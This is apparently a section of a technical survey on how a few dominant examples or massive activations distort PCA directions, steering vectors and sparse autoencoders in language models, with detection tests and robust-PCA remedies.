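Researchers also use PCA to find a direction for a concept, such as honesty, and then add that direction to a model's activations to change its output. This is called steering. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a common way to find the direction. Researchers collect pairs of prompts in which one prompt expresses the concept and the other doesn't. They subtract one activation vector from the other in each pair, multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random, and take the first principal component of the results.

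The random signs are necessary because PCA measures variation. As *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out, if every pair had exactly the same difference, there would be no variance and PC1 would be undefined. With random signs, the mean is zero on average and the covariance becomes

$$\mu\mu^\top + \Sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference before the signs and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the differences around it. PC1 lies close to $\mu$ only if $\|\mu\|^2$ is large compared with the greatest variance in $\Sigma$. Otherwise it may describe some other way in which the pairs differ.

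A single pair can change the direction of PC1. Suppose that 99 of 100 pairs have the difference $\mu$ and the remaining pair has a difference ten times as long, at right angles to $\mu$. The average squared projection is $0.99\|\mu\|^2$ along $\mu$ and $0.01 \times 100\|\mu\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2$ along the outlier, so PC1 points along the outlier. The simple average of the 100 differences would turn only about 6° away from $\mu$. PCA is therefore much less robust here than averaging.

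Bad data can also distort averages. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that corrupted examples can change both the direction and the length of an averaged steering vector, and that a wrong length can impair steering even when the direction is right. An estimator that gives outliers less weight helped in some cases. But when the corrupted examples expressed a behaviour related to the intended one, the estimator could treat the genuine examples as outliers and move the vector closer to the wrong behaviour.

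*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes more use of the concept labels. It centres activations on the average of the class means, so that a class with many examples doesn't determine the centre. It then projects the target class's displacement onto the leading contrast directions. This addresses unequal class sizes, but a few extreme examples can still shift a class mean.

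No published experiment seems to have tested whether massive activations distort concept directions obtained by PCA. When the activations of two paired prompts are subtracted, the massive values should mostly cancel if both prompts have a token with massive activations at the position being compared, because these values hardly depend on the text. A mismatch, such as comparing a full stop with massive activations in one prompt to an ordinary word in the other, could make the difference hundreds of times longer than the one due to the concept. In a set of 100 pairs, one such mismatch would determine PC1.

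## How can one detect dominant examples and decide what to do with them?

The projections of individual examples onto PC1 show whether a few of them dominate it, and computing these projections takes little compute once PC1 is known. Deciding what to do about dominant examples is harder, because every remedy discards something.

### Looking for dominant examples, step by step

The first step is to plot a histogram of the projections onto PC1, with the counts on a logarithmic scale because a group containing 1% of the examples is nearly invisible on a linear one. A single peak suggests that PC1 describes variation across the whole dataset, and two peaks of similar height suggest two large groups. A small peak far from a large one is the typical sign of dominant examples, though a long, thin tail can also indicate them.

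The next step is to plot each example's projection against its activation norm. If the examples with large projections also have large norms, the component probably reflects a few unusually large activations. Large projections with ordinary norms are more likely to come from groups that differ in direction, such as classes. Examples with large norms but small projections may be outliers in a direction that PC1 misses. A correlation coefficient is a poor substitute for the plot because a few extreme examples can determine it too. Delisle and Tan found that the correlation in Pythia-1.4B stayed above 0.999 when they left out first positions, but the model also has massive activations at other tokens.

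The next step is to compare the extreme examples with a random sample of ordinary ones. A shared blue background means little if half of all the images have one. For text, it helps to print each token with its position and the words before it, because it is easy to guess wrong about which tokens dominate. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position of each passage in Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share fell only from 76.5% to 66.7%, and with a higher limit on passage length it didn't fall at all. Dropping special tokens as well reduced it to 14.9% with the lower limit and 11.8% with the higher one. Padding is the likely reason that dropping the first position alone had so little effect. Programs often fill short passages up to a common length, and if the filler comes first, the BOS token is no longer in the first position.

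To test whether these examples cause the component, one can rank all examples by the size of their projections onto PC1, remove the top 0.1%, and recompute the mean and PC1 from the rest. One can then repeat this with the top 1% and the top 10% removed, each time recording PC1's share of the variance and the cosine between the old and new directions.

- If the share collapses and the direction turns, a few examples were setting the component.
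- If the share declines slowly and the direction stays the same, PC1 describes most of the examples.
- If the direction turns but the share stays high, the removed examples were probably hiding another strong direction. That could be a second group of outliers, so repeat the procedure from the histogram.

A stable result after removing 0.1% of the examples does not rule out dominance, because a dominant group containing 1% of them would still have at least nine tenths of its members.

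The last step is to repeat the procedure on held-out data and at other layers. A component will reappear in new data if it depends on a common property, but not if it depends on one corrupted image or odd document. Text should be split by article because tokens from the same article are related. Delisle and Tan computed the direction from 50,000 training tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B, and it also accounted for 99.9% of the variance among 200,000 test tokens.

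One can then remove the same examples at other layers, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the images they chose at layer 300. If PC1's share of the variance collapses at another layer too, the same examples dominate both layers. Some layers may not need any treatment. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, PC1 has 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at the last layer.

### The effective number of examples

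One number can summarise how many examples a component depends on. For projections $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}.$$

If $k$ examples have projections of the same size and all the others have zero, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is exactly $k$. For the six points A to F, it is $122^2/10{,}130$, or about 1.5. In the two-group model with negligible noise,

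$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{1-3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The table gives values for 10,000 examples.

| Distribution along PC1 | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of examples displaced equally | 10 |
| 1% displaced equally | 102 |
| 1% displaced by exponentially distributed amounts | 17 |
| 10% displaced equally | 1,233 |
| One bell curve | 3,333 |
| Two equal groups | 10,000 |

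The effective number can be much smaller than the number of dominant examples. In the third row, 100 examples are displaced, but the few farthest ones account for most of the total. The effective number also contains no information about PC1's share, so it makes sense to report both.

$N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ divided by the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* ranked genes by several measures, including kurtosis. The genes with the highest kurtosis had one main group of values and a few outliers, while measures designed to find two peaks mostly selected genes with two separate groups. This is a good reason to compute $N_{\text{eff}}$ before running any test for bimodality.

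### Tests for two peaks

The best-known test is Hartigan's dip test, which Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) describe in detail in *Z-Dip*. It starts from the cumulative distribution, the fraction of examples at or below each value, and finds the closest cumulative distribution whose density has a single peak. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. To judge whether a dip is large, one compares it with the dips of uniform random samples of the same size.

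This test is poorly suited to small dominant groups. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies far from the rest, the dip is about $\varepsilon/2$, however far away they are. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold for $n$ examples is roughly $0.47/\sqrt{n}$, so the test can detect a group only if it makes up at least about 3% of 1,000 examples or 0.9% of 10,000. In the batches of 128 images from Nguyen and colleagues, the test would probably detect the wide network's 14 dominant images but not the ResNet-164's two. It would also miss a long tail with no gap.

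*Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015) also finds the test too conservative for small samples. It proposes replacing the uniform samples with samples from a single-peaked distribution fitted to the data. In very large samples, however, even a trivial irregularity can count as significant. Di Martino and colleagues standardise the dip using the mean and standard deviation expected for the sample size. This makes single-peaked samples of different sizes comparable, but the score for a two-peaked distribution still grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

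A mixture fit checks whether a sum of two bell curves fits the data better than one, usually with a penalty for the extra parameters. It takes distance into account, so it can find a small, distant group that the dip test misses. But a better fit with two curves doesn't prove that there are two groups. Researchers use the same fit statistics whether they want a mixture to find real subgroups or to approximate an oddly shaped distribution (*Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*). A commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* gives an example of the problem, with a mixture fitted to data that are merely skewed.

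A mixture fit will often give a long tail of projections its own curve, so it helps to check whether there is a real gap between the fitted curves. The fit can also fail when examples are identical. In Llama, for example, the BOS token has the same activations in every text. A fitted curve can shrink onto that single value and make the likelihood arbitrarily high, unless the software sets a minimum width.

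*Good things peak in pairs* discusses a simpler score, the bimodality coefficient, which is the squared skewness plus one, all divided by the kurtosis. Values above 0.555 are supposed to indicate two peaks, but an exponential distribution, which has only one, scores 0.556. The paper recommends using the coefficient together with the dip test and looking at the distribution by eye when the two disagree. For dominant examples, the removal test matters more than any of these scores because it measures the effect on PC1 directly.

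### A norm cutoff in Qwen3-8B-Base

Norm cutoffs are a common way to remove massive tokens, but the same cutoff can work at one layer and fail at another. The SAEs in the Qwen Scope collection were trained without tokens of extreme norm, but the cutoff was not specified. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layer 7, each cutoff removes 0.8% of tokens and lowers PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median leaves almost all the massive tokens in.

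The two-group model explains the difference. If PC1's share is $w$, then $x \approx w/(1-w)$, and the displacement is $r$ times the typical length of the noise, where $r = \sqrt{x/(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))}$. The value of $r$ is about 210 at layer 7, 120 at layer 18 and 19 at layer 30. A cutoff of 20 is therefore far below the massive tokens at layer 7 but just above most of them at layer 30.

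The cutoff also changes how good an SAE appears to be. At layer 30, one Qwen Scope SAE leaves 28.4% of the variance unexplained with a cutoff of 5 but only 7.4% with a cutoff of 20, even though over 99% of the tokens are the same. The massive tokens add a lot of variance, which the SAE reconstructs well. At layer 7, they make the corresponding SAE look worse. It leaves 24% of the variance unexplained without them and 102% with them, which is a larger error than replacing every activation with the mean would give.

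A fixed multiple of the median is thus a risky cutoff. It is safer to plot the norms at each layer and put the cutoff in the gap, or to select the tokens at an early layer and remove them at every layer. Removing tokens by rank can also leave too many behind. At layer 7, removing the top 0.1% would leave seven eighths of the massive tokens, and by the same calculation PC1's share would still be about 99.7%.

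### Robust PCA and the choice of centre

Sometimes there is no clear gap, and any cutoff would be arbitrary. Robust PCA methods limit the influence of distant examples without requiring a decision about each one. In spherical PCA, one subtracts a centre, scales every example to length one, and computes the principal directions of the result. *RobPy* (2024), a software package, uses the matrix

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top}{\|x_i-\hat\mu\|^2},$$

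where $\hat\mu$ is a robust centre, such as the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples.

When activations are scaled to length one, the choice of centre matters a great deal. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, the massive tokens make up 0.8% of all tokens and are displaced by 210 noise lengths, which pulls the mean about 1.7 noise lengths towards them. Nearly all ordinary tokens then lie on the other side of the mean, so scaling around it would leave about 74% of the total squared length along the old PC1. The spatial median hardly moves. With it as the centre, the massive tokens would contribute only about 0.8% of the total squared length, less than the 2.9% along the leading direction among ordinary tokens, so they would no longer determine PC1.

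*Spatial Sign based Principal Component Analysis for High Dimensional Data* (2024) notes that a related method, based on the multivariate Kendall's tau matrix, doesn't need a centre. It uses the differences between pairs of examples. With 50,000 tokens there are about 1.25 billion pairs, so in practice one would use a sample of them.

According to *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018), spherical PCA recovers the principal directions under fairly general conditions, but not the variances along them. Its PC1 share is therefore not comparable with the usual one. *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis* examines several compromises between spherical and ordinary PCA. Winsorizing leaves the half of the examples nearest the center unchanged and pulls the rest in to the median distance. Other compromises give the most distant examples no weight.

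These methods have a breakdown value of about 50%, which means that outliers can't make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large unless they make up about half of the data. But PC1 may still fail to describe the ordinary examples. If 11% of images are dominant and share a direction, as in the wide network, they still contribute about 11% of the squared length after scaling, which is enough to determine PC1 if no direction among the ordinary examples accounts for more. Giving distant examples zero weight would avoid this.

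There are also more elaborate methods. ROBPCA finds the least outlying examples, projects the data onto their leading directions, and robustly estimates the covariance there, but it is fairly slow on large datasets. *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* (2010) identifies the outliers and the space containing the other examples at the same time, but it assumes that this space has few dimensions. Ordinary activations often vary in hundreds of directions, so the assumption may not hold well. Massive tokens are usually easy to identify, so removing them and running ordinary PCA is simpler and probably just as good.

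### Preprocessing for sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan compared several ways of preparing activations for an SAE. They reversed each transformation before measuring the results, so the errors below are in the original units. Each SAE had at most 64 active features per token, or 63 plus the PC1 coordinate when they removed PC1. Coordinate normalisation subtracts the average entry of each centred activation vector and then scales the vector to length one. (It also stores two extra numbers per token, to undo this.)

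| Preprocessing | GPT-2, content variance unexplained | GPT-2, loss | Qwen-2.5-7B, content variance unexplained | Qwen-2.5-7B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| PC1 removed | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Coordinate normalisation | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Large tokens left out of training | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |

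The last row shows the results of applying an SAE to large activations that were absent from its training data. Its errors on them were enormous, and the language model's predictions got much worse. On the remaining tokens, the GPT-2 SAE did about as well as the others, leaving 13.4% of the content variance unexplained. One could use it only on ordinary tokens and leave the large activations unchanged, but then it would explain nothing about the tokens that have them.

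In Qwen, training the SAE without large tokens made it worse even on ordinary tokens, leaving 34.3% unexplained compared with 27.8% for the standard SAE. Centring on the training mean is a likely reason here too. Delisle and Tan's error figures for ordinary tokens imply that 95% of their squared distance from that mean lies along PC1 in Qwen, and 30% in GPT-2. The two-group model predicts 94% and 30% if the massive tokens have pulled the mean away from the ordinary ones. If the filtered training data were still centred on the original mean, the SAE had to reconstruct a large offset in every ordinary token. This would also explain why scaling activations to length one hurts in Qwen but hardly matters in GPT-2. Recomputing the mean after filtering would test this explanation.

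Scaling also changes how to interpret an error figure. One of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs normalises each token. For this SAE, the unexplained fraction of the content variance is 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction in the original units, but 1.03 times in the normalised units. Scaling keeps every token and its direction, but it discards the token's norm unless one stores it separately.

Whitening rescales the principal coordinates so that all directions have about the same variance. Delisle and Tan first added $10^{-4}\lambda_1$ to each variance to avoid dividing by tiny numbers. In Qwen, this constant is much larger than the average variance of the directions other than PC1, which is only about $3 \times 10^{-7}\lambda_1$, so the main effect is to shrink PC1 a hundredfold relative to the other directions. This is close to removing PC1, which probably explains why the two methods had similar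 content errors. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, while removing PC1 lowered it. Whitening also isn't useful for finding a main direction, since full whitening gives all directions equal variance.

Removing PC1 keeps all the tokens and loses only one coordinate per token, which can be stored and added back. It also removes most of the shift that massive tokens cause in the mean, because that shift is mostly along PC1. Removing one component may be enough. In a small experiment with Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the percentage of top-50 features shared between two runs from 4% to 86%. Removing 2 to 50 components gave no clear further improvement, with 74% to 90% shared.

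### Which remedy for which question?

Excluding the dominant examples and recomputing the mean and PC1 is a good way to describe ordinary inputs. Unlike scaling or whitening, it leaves the arrangement of the other examples intact. If there is no clear gap between dominant and ordinary examples, spherical PCA with a robust centre, or one of its variants, is a better choice. Removing PC1 is less suitable because it also discards any ordinary variation along that direction and leaves the dominant examples in the data, where they may still be outliers in other directions.

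When comparing layers, one should remove the same examples from both. If each layer has its own cutoff, the remaining examples may differ, and the rows of the two activation matrices would then no longer match. Removing each layer's PC1 keeps the rows matched, but it can hide a real difference if different examples dominate the two layers. Using a second similarity measure besides CKA also helps. On one dataset, Cloos and colleagues found that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

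Removing PC1 works well for crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two layers jointly. For layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that two runs shared only 3% of their top 50 features, even when each layer had its own overall scale. Removing PC1 from both layers raised the shared fraction to 93%.

An explanation of the whole computation has to include the dominant examples, because the network may depend on them. For language models, the best option so far is to train a sparse autoencoder on activations with PC1 removed and keep PC1 as a separate term. The explanation should then also cover what PC1 does, such as supporting attention sinks, because storing PC1's coordinate preserves its effect on the model without explaining it.

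Whatever its question, a study should report its main results with and without the dominant examples, the rule for choosing them, how many the rule removed, and, for language models, the length of the texts. For the Qwen Scope SAE at layer 30, this would mean giving both 7.4% and 28.4% as the unexplained variance, along with the two cutoffs.
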